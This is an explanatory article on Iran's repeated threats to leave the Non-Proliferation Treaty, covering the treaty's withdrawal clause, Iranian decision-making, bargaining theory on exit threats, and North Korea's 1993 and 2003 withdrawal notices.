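# Iran's threats to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty as bargaining leverage

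## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, its exit clause and who decides in Iran

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 1970, and Iran has been a party from the beginning. Article X gives every party the right to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Since 2018, Iranian ministers and members of parliament have repeatedly threatened to leave unless other governments took or refrained from certain actions. As of late November 2026, Iran had not given notice.

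It seems odd that Iran was still discussing whether to leave the treaty in 2026, years after first raising the option, because leaving requires nobody else's consent. In April 2019, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif told state media that Iran's choices were "numerous" and that leaving the treaty was one of them, according to *Iran and the NPT*, a chronology from the United States Institute of Peace. On 4 October 2026, when asked whether the foreign ministry meant to use a parliamentary exit bill as diplomatic leverage, its spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, called the debate very serious and said Iran was a member for now, according to Sputnik's Persian service (اسپوتنیک ایران, *بقائی*, 2026).

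A government that repeats a threat for that long may benefit from the threat itself, or the people making it may lack the power to carry it out. Judging between these explanations requires knowing some treaty law and Iranian procedure, and news reports are often vague about both.

### What Iran promised and what it got

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that definition. Every other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, as Iran did.

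Four articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), set out the bargain for members without nuclear weapons. Under Article II they give up making or acquiring nuclear weapons, and under Article III they accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all parties, including the five nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Iranian critics of the treaty say that Iran has kept its commitments and received little in return. In March 2026 Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman for the parliament's national security commission, wrote that membership "has had no benefit for us" (quoted in Flatoff, 2026, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*).

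Article III leaves the details of inspection to a separate safeguards agreement between each state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran's took effect on 15 May 1974 and covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on its territory or under its control. Iran keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium and tells the agency how its facilities are laid out, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. Under IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), the aim is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of material to weapons or to unknown purposes, and deterrence through the risk of early detection.

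If the agency cannot verify that nothing has gone missing, its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can report the country to the UN Security Council. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and reported it the following February. It found Iran in noncompliance again on 12 June 2025.

Inspections work best on facilities that a state has declared. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed nuclear facilities that Iran had not reported, and the IAEA pressed Iran to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access at shorter notice. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and so has treated it as voluntary, applying or dropping it as relations allowed. It stopped applying the protocol after the IAEA Board reported it to the Security Council in 2006, resumed in January 2016 and stopped again in February 2021. In 2021 it undertook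 to go on applying its 1974 safeguards agreement "without limitation", according to *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Iran can drop the protocol without breaking its promises under the NPT, but Article III makes inspections under the safeguards agreement a condition of membership.

### How a state leaves, and what it leaves behind

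The withdrawal clause is one paragraph long. It involves four steps:

1. The state decides for itself that "extraordinary events", which must have to do with what the treaty covers, "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country".
2. It gives notice to all the other parties and to the Security Council.
3. It includes in the notice a statement of the events it has in mind.
4. It waits three months, the notice period, during which it is still a party and still owes everything it owed before, inspections included.

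A state can leave the treaty without anyone's approval. The words "if it decides" leave the judgement to the departing state, and the Security Council receives the notice but has no power under the treaty to refuse it. The wording does limit the reasons a little, because they must relate to the treaty's subject matter. A government that left over sanctions for human-rights abuses would struggle to show that connection. Military attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA inspection fit the wording far better, so Iran's legal case for leaving was probably stronger after Israel and the United States bombed such sites in June 2025 than in 2019.

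Iranian politicians sometimes speak of "suspending" the treaty, as the head of the parliament's nuclear committee did in June 2019, but Article X provides only for withdrawal. The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, but in May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, so a party can't wait for it to expire. Since then, withdrawal under Article X has been the only exit the treaty itself offers, and North Korea is the only state that has ever announced its withdrawal.

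Iran's threat to leave the treaty is serious because withdrawal would end both its Article II promise not to build nuclear weapons and the means of checking that promise. Both would lapse on the day withdrawal took effect, since Article 26 of Iran's safeguards agreement keeps the agreement in force only "as long as Iran is party to the Treaty". Inspectors would lose their right of entry, and Iran would no longer have to account for its uranium.

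Of the arrangements that would survive Iran's withdrawal from the treaty, the least significant are older inspection agreements, such as the three-way accord with the United States in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1969). Article 23 of Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement suspends safeguards under such accords only while the 1974 agreement is in force, so on paper they could resume if it lapsed. But they date from a period of American nuclear cooperation that ended in 1979, and would hardly apply to the enrichment plants Iran built decades later.

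Article III of the treaty forbids every party to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards, and it makes no exception for states outside the treaty. If Iran left the treaty, Russia, which built Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and supplies its fuel, would therefore need a new inspection arrangement in place before it could lawfully send more. Under the general law of treaties, Iran would also remain answerable for breaches it had committed while a party.

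The most significant demands on Iran that would survive its withdrawal from the NPT are those of the UN Security Council. Between 2006 and 2010, the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. Among other things, they required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, suspend work on a heavy-water reactor, cooperate fully with the IAEA's investigation and ratify the Additional Protocol. The legal force of these demands comes from the UN Charter, not the NPT. Whether they apply today is disputed because of how they were reinstated.

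### The 2015 deal and snapback

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. In exchange for relief from sanctions, Iran accepted closer monitoring, including under the Additional Protocol, and limits on its nuclear programme, such as a cap of 300 kilograms on its stock of low-enriched uranium. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). Its six earlier resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme ended on 16 January 2016, when the deal's main terms took effect.

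The deal was a separate undertaking on top of the NPT and had its own ways out. A party with a complaint could take it to a Joint Commission of all the participants. If the commission and the follow-up stages failed to settle the matter, the complaining party could take the case to the Security Council and could also treat the failure as grounds to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". Another paragraph recorded that Iran would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to do the same. President Hassan Rouhani cited that paragraph when Iran began to scale back its compliance in May 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal and announced the return of its sanctions. All of this took place under the deal, and Iran's membership of the NPT was never legally in question.

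Snapback was the last stage of the dispute route, and the negotiators built it to get round the veto. Any one of the Security Council's five permanent members can normally block a sanctions resolution, and Russia or China might well have blocked a new one against Iran. Resolution 2231 therefore turned the question around:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that another participant, in practice Iran, is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
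2. A period of 30 days begins. Within it the Council has to vote on a resolution to *keep* the old sanctions lifted.
3. If the Council adopts no such resolution by the end of the thirtieth day, the six earlier resolutions apply again automatically.

Under this design, a Russian or Chinese veto was useless because both countries would have wanted the resolution to continue sanctions relief to pass, and vetoing it would only have brought the sanctions back. Britain, France or the United States could each have ended the relief alone by vetoing the resolution. The American representative drew attention to this "snap-back" system at the Council's meeting in 2015, according to the United Nations account.

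The snapback mechanism in Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025. After that, any new UN sanctions on Iran would have needed an ordinary Security Council vote, subject to veto. Britain, France and Germany (the E3), the three European parties to the nuclear deal, gave their notification on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia and China reject the restoration as invalid. On their reading, the old demands on enrichment and inspections no longer apply, and an Iran outside the NPT would face far fewer legal limits than it would on the European reading.

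The expiry date mattered particularly for Iran's threats. Until September 2025, Iranian officials could threaten to withdraw from the treaty to deter a decision that the E3 had not yet taken. Once the E3 had taken it, Iran could only use later threats to prevent something else.

### Who could take Iran out

On paper, withdrawal begins in the Majlis, Iran's 290-seat parliament. Iran's constitution requires parliament to approve treaties, and members infer that it must also approve leaving them. Amir Hayat-Moghaddam, a member of the national security committee, said in November 2025, "Legally, however, withdrawal from international treaties falls within parliament's authority." He added that parliament would coordinate any such step with the Supreme National Security Council, where Iran's civilian and military leaders set security policy together. Both remarks appear in *Iran weighs NPT withdrawal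 after IAEA censure* (2025) by Iran International, a London-based channel critical of the Iranian government.

Fifteen deputies are enough to introduce a bill. It goes to the Presiding Board, which controls the agenda, then normally to a committee, and then through two readings in the full chamber. Sponsors can request a faster process by marking the bill urgent, but the chamber must first vote to approve the urgency. Single urgency moves a bill to the front of the committee's queue. Double urgency skips the committee and brings the bill to the full chamber within about a day. Triple urgency, meant for emergencies, brings it to the full chamber at the same sitting. Iranian media described an exit bill of March 2026 as one for "triple urgency", but Flatoff notes that the Majlis had not met in person at that point since the war began on 28 February.

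If the Majlis passes a bill, it goes to the twelve-member Guardian Council, which can reject it. The Supreme Leader appoints six of the members directly. The Majlis elects the other six, all jurists, from a list drawn up by the head of the judiciary, whom the Leader also appoints.

The political route to withdrawal runs through the Supreme National Security Council, whose decisions take effect only with the Supreme Leader's approval. This route appears to matter more than the legislative one. According to USIP, the Leader has the final say on the nuclear programme. *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a dispatch from the German news agency dpa published by Ghana News Agency, states that withdrawal could not go ahead without his approval. It also reports that in September 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi opposed leaving, while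 hardliners in parliament were preparing a withdrawal bill.

On 23 November 2026 Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Majlis national security committee, which would handle an exit bill, said that such bills had been drafted and registered. He added that the decision belongs to the state as a whole, and that once the state reaches it, the Majlis is ready to give officials legal cover through urgent bills. Парламентская газета, the Russian parliament's newspaper, carried his remarks in *Fars* (2026). They are the plainest evidence that parliament would be ratifying a choice made above it, which reverses the textbook order.

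Deputies have clear reasons to keep filing exit bills. A bill takes fifteen signatures, makes headlines abroad and shows voters at home that their deputy is standing up to the West, without committing the government to anything. On the day of Azizi's remarks, Baghaei acknowledged the discussions but said that the NPT applies to Iran for as long as Iran belongs to it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026).

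Stopping a bill is just as easy, because nobody has to vote against it. The Presiding Board can leave it off the agenda, the committee can keep studying it, or the security council can signal that the timing is wrong. In September 2025 the commission's spokesman said that a draft text existed but was not yet on the official agenda. A year later deputies were submitting a bill to the Presiding Board, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), an English-language report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. The proposal had not been publicly defeated by mid-November 2026, when deputies were still debating it, judging by the title of Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

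The Majlis can move fast when the leadership wants it to. After the attacks of June 2025, it passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the suspension was in force by early July. Procedure is therefore unlikely to explain why the bills to leave the treaty have stalled. The delay should reassure other governments only modestly, since the drafts are ready and the parliamentary stage might take only days.

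The weight of an Iranian threat therefore depends on who makes it. A deputy who announces a bill reveals the mood of a faction. The secretary of the Supreme National Security Council is much closer to the decision. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, who held that post, suggested on 1 November 2026 that Iran could leave if hostilities resumed. His statement deserved far more weight than draft laws, but it was conditional and was not a notice of withdrawal.

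### Four acts that the news runs together

The dpa dispatch of September 2025 had a headline about Iran's "first steps" out of the treaty, but it described a draft that had not reached the parliamentary agenda. This kind of confusion is common and comes from treating four different acts as stages of one.

| Act | Who performs it | Effect under the NPT | Iran's record to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
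| Filing an exit bill | Fifteen or more deputies | None | Several times |
| Passing an exit bill | The Majlis, then the Guardian Council | None until the government gives notice | Never |
| Notifying withdrawal | The government, to all parties and the Security Council | Starts the three months; all duties continue meanwhile | Never |
| Restricting inspections while remaining a party | The government, the Majlis or the Supreme National Security Council | Membership continues; a breach if the restriction cuts into the safeguards agreement | In 2021, and again from 2025 |

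The last row covers what Iran has actually done, which does not require leaving the treaty. The 2021 restrictions mainly affected the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring under the 2015 deal. The 2025 law went further and restricted cooperation under the safeguards agreement itself. Press TV (2025) presented it as a protest against an IAEA resolution that, in the broadcaster's account, the attackers had used to justify the strikes. Since then, the Supreme National Security Council has helped set the terms of access. In June 2026, Baghaei described continued cooperation as based on the existing framework and the council's decision, according to Press TV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026).

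The safeguards agreement has no clause that lets Iran suspend it. Iran has not claimed that its obligations have ended, but it argues that it cannot carry them out under fire. In September 2026 it rejected the agency's demand for routine inspections, saying they were "materially impracticable" during continuous aggression, as quoted in Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). This argument has some merit for sites that lie in ruins or may be bombed again, but it is a weaker reason for keeping inspectors out of places that nobody has attacked.

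The Congressional Research Service reports that the IAEA has carried out almost no safeguards work in Iran since 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began their attacks. Much of what withdrawal would end in practice had therefore already stopped by the autumn, while Iran was still a party to the treaty. Withdrawal under Article X would also formally end Iran's promise not to build a nuclear weapon and its duty to let the inspectors back in.

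## How a threat to leave a treaty can win concessions

A threat to leave a treaty, or exit threat, can win a concession only if the governments it targets believe both that the state will leave if they ignore the threat (credibility) and that it will stay if they give way (assurance). The threatening state can easily strengthen one of these beliefs while weakening the other.

### Complaining and leaving

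In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and push for change, which he called voice. Loyalty, his third term, slows exit and allows time for voice to work.

In *Exit from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) apply the scheme to governments. They count debating, voting, backroom deals and the rest of everyday diplomacy as voice, and find that exit often comes after those methods have failed. Leaving, or threatening to, then becomes a form of brinkmanship, because the other members have to decide whether losing a member would be worse for them than making some changes.

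Iran can argue its case at NPT conferences and at the IAEA. But its main complaints are about sanctions and, since 2025, air strikes, and no NPT meeting can lift American sanctions or stop the strikes. When Iranian officials threaten to leave, they are using Iran's membership as leverage over decisions that other governments make outside the treaty.

### What an alternative is worth

In bargaining theory, an outside option is what one side can get by walking away from the deal. Suppose that two evenly matched people are dividing 100 and would settle on 50 each if neither had an outside option. One of them then receives an outside offer of 30. Economists had often assumed that this person would get the 30 plus half of the remaining 70, for a split of 65 to 35.

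Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared that method with an analysis of how each side would bargain if it played well. In their analysis, the offer of 30 changes nothing, because nobody would give up 50 to collect 30. An offer of 60 would matter, because the other side would have to match it, but it would have no reason to go higher. This prediction performed well in their experiment.

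The result implies that a state's right to leave a treaty should win it nothing if the state would be worse off outside. Real governments have slightly more scope to bluff, because the simple version of the theory assumes that each side knows how good the other's alternatives are. The E3 could not know how the Supreme Leader judged the consequences of leaving. An exit that would have been a mistake for Iran might still have looked possible to them, and a possible exit can be worth making concessions to prevent.

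### Would the state really leave?

Take a state under pressure, and count staying in the treaty under that pressure as zero. Let G be what the state would gain by leaving, such as freedom from inspectors and a legal route to a bomb. Let C be the damage it would suffer if its departure provoked an attack, and q the chance of such an attack. Leaving is then worth G − q × C, so the state leaves only if

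G > q × C.

With invented values of G = 5 and C = 100, q has to be below 0.05. A government that saw a one-in-ten chance of attack would be accepting an expected loss of 10 for a gain of 5, and anyone who knew this would treat its threat as a bluff. Because the possible damage is so large, a small change in the risk of attack can determine whether the threat is believable.

Two months before the strikes of June 2025, Kwong (2025) assessed the risk to Iran in *Bargaining Short of the Bomb*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. She thought that other states would very probably detect a decision to build weapons, and that Israel, perhaps joined by the United States, would almost certainly respond with force. Leaving the treaty without building a bomb looked less dangerous. Even so, once the inspectors had gone, Israel might mistake ambiguous activity for an attempt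 to build one and attack. Nobody can estimate that risk reliably, but a figure below one in twenty would be optimistic.

If a state has been attacked while still a member and expects to be bombed whether it stays or leaves, q should include only the chance of attack that leaving adds, which may be small. That makes its threat to leave more credible. But bombing may also reduce G, since a country whose enrichment plants have been destroyed can do less with its freedom from the treaty.

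### Would it stay if it got its way?

The other side doesn't know G or q and has to work with estimates. Suppose it is considering some form of pressure, such as renewed sanctions, that would bring it a benefit B. Let L be its loss if the state leaves the treaty, p1 the chance of exit if it presses, and p0 the chance of exit if it holds back. Pressing is worth B − p1 × L. Holding back is worth −p0 × L, because the state might leave anyway. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if

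(p1 − p0) × L > B.

Here are four cases, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | p1 | p0 | L | (p1 − p0) × L | B | Better choice for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit is likely only under pressure | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | 16 | 10 | Hold back |
| Exit is fairly likely either way | 0.5 | 0.35 | 40 | 6 | 10 | Press |
| The threat looks like a bluff | 0.15 | 0.1 | 40 | 2 | 10 | Press |
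| Inspectors are already shut out | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 | 8 | 10 | Press |

If p0 rises from 0.1 to 0.35 and nothing else changes, the state becomes more likely to leave overall, but its threat stops working because the other side concludes that it would gain too little from restraint. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls the difficulty of pairing a credible threat with a believable promise the "assurance dilemma".

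Fierce language can cause this problem. A minister who calls leaving the treaty a vital national interest raises p1 but probably raises p0 too, because that interest would remain even if the sanctions plan were dropped. Kwong observed that by April 2025 Iranian leaders were regularly describing withdrawal as a national security imperative. That may have made them sound more serious, but it gave the E3 little reason to think that a concession would keep Iran in the treaty.

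A state that seems set on leaving (a high p0) may also provoke the attack it was trying to deter. If the other side holds back, its expected loss is 14 (0.35 × 40) when p0 is 0.35, compared with 4 when p0 is 0.1. If it could remove the danger by force at a loss of 10, force would be the better choice in the first case but not in the second.

The last row of the table covers what a state can still threaten. A state that stays in the treaty but keeps inspectors out, as Iran has done, has already caused part of the loss that its exit would bring, so it can no longer use that part as a threat.

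### How much nuclear capacity helps

Nuclear latency is the capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. A state with more latency has more to gain by leaving the NPT, so G is higher and its exit threats might seem to carry more weight.

Stronger reasons to leave help a state's threat only up to a point, because the state also has to want to stay once it gets its way. Suppose the state gets relief worth R if the other side holds back, and would lose that relief by leaving. Under pressure, it leaves if G − q × C is above zero. With the relief, it stays if G − q × C is below R. The threat has both credibility and assurance only when G − q × C is between zero and R.

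With R = 6, C = 100 and q = 0.03, a state with a G of 2 is bluffing, because leaving would be worth −1. At a G of 5, leaving is worth 2, so the state would go if pressed and stay if satisfied. At a G of 12, leaving is worth 9, and the state goes whatever the others do. (This holds q fixed. In practice a state close to a bomb may face a higher risk of attack, which would pull the other way.)

*Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) studies governments that use the threat of building nuclear weapons as a bargaining chip. It finds that the threat works best when a country has neither too little nor too much latency, meaning the ability to build such weapons. Volpe's later book, *Leveraging Latency*, tested the argument on Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, all of which used their latency to bargain with superpowers. The sweet spot is around the capacity to produce fissile material, the uranium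 or plutonium at the heart of a bomb, according to New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"*.

A country with uranium mines, a small research reactor and no means of making bomb fuel will struggle to convince anyone that it is about to arm. A country on the threshold of a bomb can easily make that threat believable, but it struggles to convince others that it will stop in return for concessions. Iran had reached that threshold by October 2023, when it could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a study of Iran's conduct in the regional conflict of 2023–25, places it outside Volpe's sweet spot for that reason. Kwong similarly wrote that Iran's expanded programme and its limits on monitoring had made the threat of a bomb "too credible".

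Volpe studied threats to build a nuclear weapon, which are slightly different from threats to leave a treaty because a government could leave the NPT and never build one. But both rely on the fear that the state will arm. Volpe also concentrated on compellence, which means getting an opponent to do something new. Many Iranian exit threats have aimed at deterrence, which means getting an opponent to leave things as they are. Scholars usually consider deterrence easier.

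The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues that nuclear latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons, can serve as a deterrent. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his 2024 book, lists Argentina, Germany, Spain, Taiwan and Iran as countries that used this ability to ward off military threats and gain political influence. A state can warn that it will build weapons if attacked, or that it will build them and then use them against the attacker. It can also leave its enemies unsure whether it already has a few.

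Fuhrmann argues that success requires a state to be able to produce fissile material, to have a great deal at stake, and to have a programme that is not clearly meant for weapons. In *Reaping Rewards*, Fuhrmann (2024) estimated how acquiring nuclear latency affects deadly military disputes, international crises, other countries' foreign policy preferences and the stationing of American troops. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that states with latent capabilities and restrained programmes tend to benefit, with adversaries more likely to adopt policies that suit them. States that actively pursue weapons often meet entrenched opposition and risk preventive strikes.

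Volpe and Fuhrmann agree more than their conclusions suggest. Fuhrmann's condition that a programme not look plainly military has much the same effect as a low p0, because it lets adversaries believe that the other side will match their restraint. They differ over how far additional capacity weakens that belief. Volpe argues that capacity makes promises of restraint harder to believe, while Fuhrmann's conditions put more weight on the programme's apparent purpose. Iran is an awkward case for Fuhrmann because it arguably met all three of his conditions from 2023 to 2025, yet its latency failed to deter major attacks, as *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* concludes.

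### The steps open to Iran

Kwong analyzed withdrawal itself. She thought Iran was running out of leverage and might see the threat to leave the treaty as one of its strongest remaining bargaining tools, and she traced how Iran could use the threat in stages.

Iran could begin by threatening to leave unless it got sanctions relief or the United States restrained Israel. Kwong expected even a verbal threat at this stage to bring diplomatic, economic and legal countermeasures, and perhaps military ones. Neighbours might respond by building up their own nuclear options, which would reduce any security Iran gained from being close to a bomb. Saudi Arabia has said it will develop nuclear weapons if Iran does.

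Senior officials had indicated that Iran would withdraw if the E3 triggered snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. She also warned that if the E3 then held back for reasons of their own, Tehran might still conclude that the threat had stopped them.

If threats failed, Iran could give formal notice under Article X. The three-month notice period would put other governments under time pressure, and Iran could offer to retract the notice in exchange for concessions. In the model above, giving notice raises p1 close to 1. This helps Iran only if other governments also believe that Iran would retract the notice if they made concessions.

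Iran could then let the notice period run out, leave, and offer to return in exchange for concessions. Kwong doubted, persuasively, that this would work. Governments that had tried and failed to keep Iran in the treaty would have little faith in a bargain to bring it back. Because the treaty would no longer bar Iran from building a bomb, they might also decide that only the harshest measures were left. If Kwong is right, Iran's leverage peaks before it leaves and falls afterwards, so it has reason to keep threatening to leave without ever doing so.

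Kwong did not think that punishment alone would keep Iran in. Iranians had lived under sanctions for years, Russia was likely to shelter Iran from new ones, and China seemed increasingly willing to do the same. She proposed a mixture:

- **Conditional relief.** Iran would restate its commitment to the treaty at the highest level, comply fully with its safeguards agreement and accept stopgap limits, for instance on enrichment. In return, European governments would ease the restrictions that hold back Iran's trade with the Gulf states, and press Washington to lift some of its secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign firms for dealing with Iran.
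- **A penalty in reserve.** If Iran broke the terms or invoked Article X, the E3 would trigger snapback before it expired in October 2025.
- **Reassurance.** American officials would explain that leaving would make Iran more exposed to attack, without threatening one, and would promise restraint if Iran stayed in the treaty and stopped its most worrying nuclear work.
- **Messages from other states.** China could tell Tehran that membership made it safer. Brazil and Egypt could point out that membership is what guarantees its right to peaceful nuclear technology.

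The mixture follows the logic of assurance. Relief that Iran can enjoy only as a member raises R, so a satisfied Iran has more reason to stay. One objection is that rewarding Iran's threat might encourage other members to make their own. Kwong's terms partly address this, because Iran would have to do much more than remain a member to receive the relief.

The penalty and the reassurance are the weaker parts. Snapback could discourage an Iranian exit only until the E3 used it, and they started the procedure in August 2025 although Iran had not given notice of withdrawal. The promise of American restraint would have been hard to believe after June 2025, when the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites while Iran was still a party to the NPT. The promise also depended on Iran stopping its most worrying nuclear work, so the strikes don't show that Washington would have broken such a bargain,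 but they make it harder to persuade Tehran that membership keeps it safe.

### What happened to other exit threats

The best statistics on leaving concern international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used news archives, organisations' records and other sources to assemble data on 198 countries and 534 organisations from 1914 to 2022. They found 488 exits, made up of 387 voluntary withdrawals and 101 suspensions. The withdrawals average three or four a year worldwide, and the rate has not risen in recent years.

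Countries threaten to leave international organizations far more often than they leave. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) cite an estimate from their book that about 90 per cent of threats do not end in withdrawal. The exact figure is a little uncertain, since *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*, Khan's December 2025 interview, quotes Vabulas as saying 80 per cent.

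Threats not carried out include those dropped by governments that got what they wanted and those dropped by governments that were bluffing and got nothing, so neither number measures how often threats fail. Good Authority's *good to know exiting an international organization* reports, from the same research, that two thirds of withdrawals were meant to negotiate change, but this figure doesn't show whether governments got the change they wanted. Exits sometimes prompt reforms, but exit alone rarely leads to deep changes.

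Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) found more than 120 threats to withdraw from regional organisations since 1945 and over 50 actual exits. That is many more exits per threat than one in ten, though some states may have left without threatening first. In their case studies, the response to a threat depended on how much pressure it created, on outside opportunities for reform, and on how members' power and preferences aligned. The organisations often became stronger afterwards.

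The clearest success is President Trump's 2018 threat to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which governs the exchange of mail between countries. The United States won lower costs for itself, particularly compared with China, and rescinded its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *Successes & Messes*, attributes the result to a credible threat that the White House repeated before and during the talks.

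Both conditions held when the United States threatened to leave the postal union. No country was going to attack it for leaving, so q × C was close to zero. Its demand was narrow, and once the other members had met it, the United States had no obvious reason to leave, so p0 was low. The other members also stood to lose one of the world's largest mail markets. Iran has few of these advantages.

Trump's threat to leave NATO the same year is harder to assess. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that the allies sped up their increases in defence spending afterwards, but the allies had agreed on the target of 2 per cent of GDP in 2014. The threat may have hastened increases they had already chosen to make. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) cite the replacement of the North American Free Trade Agreement as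 another bargain won by threatening exit. All three threats came from the most powerful member of the group.

According to the 2026 brief, states that are losing power are more likely to withdraw because they expect their bargaining position to get worse and see less reason to wait. States whose preferences have moved away from those of other members are also more likely to withdraw. Both descriptions fit the Iran of 2025 fairly well, yet it stayed in the NPT. The brief also warns that governments lose credibility when they make too many threats without carrying them out, a warning that applies directly to Iran's long series of threats.

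Motive also matters. Vabulas told Khan that governments that backed down from threats to leave the International Criminal Court had usually had a change of heart, new leadership or some progress in talks. Those that left were often trying to escape accountability. Burundi, for instance, completed its withdrawal in 2017 after the court began investigating abuses there. A threat from a government under investigation is hard to interpret because the government may want a better deal or may just want the investigators gone. Iran, which the IAEA Board had twice found in noncompliance, could have had either motive.

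These findings apply only in part to an arms treaty. The dataset covers organisations with at least three members, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. It leaves out treaties without a standing organisation, such as New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. An Iranian withdrawal from the NPT would not count as an exit in these data, because the NPT has no secretariat of its own and the IAEA is a separate organisation that Iran could remain in.

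The consequences of leaving differ too. A state that quits an organisation mainly damages its reputation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that political risk firms are more likely to downgrade it, other countries sign fewer treaties with it, and it has less chance of a temporary seat on the Security Council. Those losses would matter less to a government already under heavy sanctions. The danger of attack would matter far more, and states don't typically face that danger when they leave a trade body or a fisheries commission.

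Most organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas regard as an opportunity to persuade the departing member to stay. Article X of the NPT allows only three months. Returning to the NPT would also be harder. About half of the states that withdraw from an organisation later return, often after a change of government. A state that left the NPT and built a bomb could rejoin only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it would have to give up the bomb.

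## North Korea's withdrawal notices of 1993 and 2003

North Korea is the only state to have invoked Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause, so its case is the only precedent for those arguing for or against an Iranian withdrawal. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the notice a day before it took effect. While the notice was suspended, North Korea obtained a promise of two nuclear power reactors and yearly shipments of oil. It declared the suspension over in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

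### The dispute over plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union would not supply power reactors otherwise. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took until April 1992. The following month it showed IAEA inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all the plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. The agency's analysis pointed to several operations, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an extract from the agency's published history. North Korea therefore had more plutonium than it admitted, but nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

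The waste left over from separation might have settled the matter. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures of the kind that usually hold such waste. North Korea had camouflaged them, partly by planting trees, and refused a visit, saying they were military buildings. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, then demanded a "special inspection", the agency's first attempt to use its right to inspect an undeclared location. The Board backed him on 25 February 1993, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal.

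North Korea's 1993 notice named two extraordinary events. Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal* identifies them as a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and the IAEA Board's demand for inspections. North Korea was treating an attempt to enforce its obligations as grounds for escaping them. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April, but China opposed a binding demand. On 11 May the Council merely invited North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

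American and North Korean officials met in New York, and on 11 June North Korea agreed to suspend its withdrawal. In return, according to its state news agency, KCNA (2003), the United States promised to respect its sovereignty and not to use or threaten force. North Korea did not cancel the notice and reserved the right to decide how long the suspension would last. It then claimed a "unique status" under which it owed inspectors only enough access to keep their monitoring equipment running. The IAEA held that the safeguards agreement still applied in full. By December 1993, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), Blix was reporting that such limited inspections gave no meaningful assurance.

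### What the notice bought

Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said in a March 2003 Frontline interview that Washington wanted talks because North Korea had announced it was leaving the treaty. The notice therefore won North Korea a negotiation with the United States and a written assurance about the use of force. The idea of exchanging North Korea's reactors for modern ones came up in July 1993, a month after North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and the United States took more than a year to turn it into a proposal.

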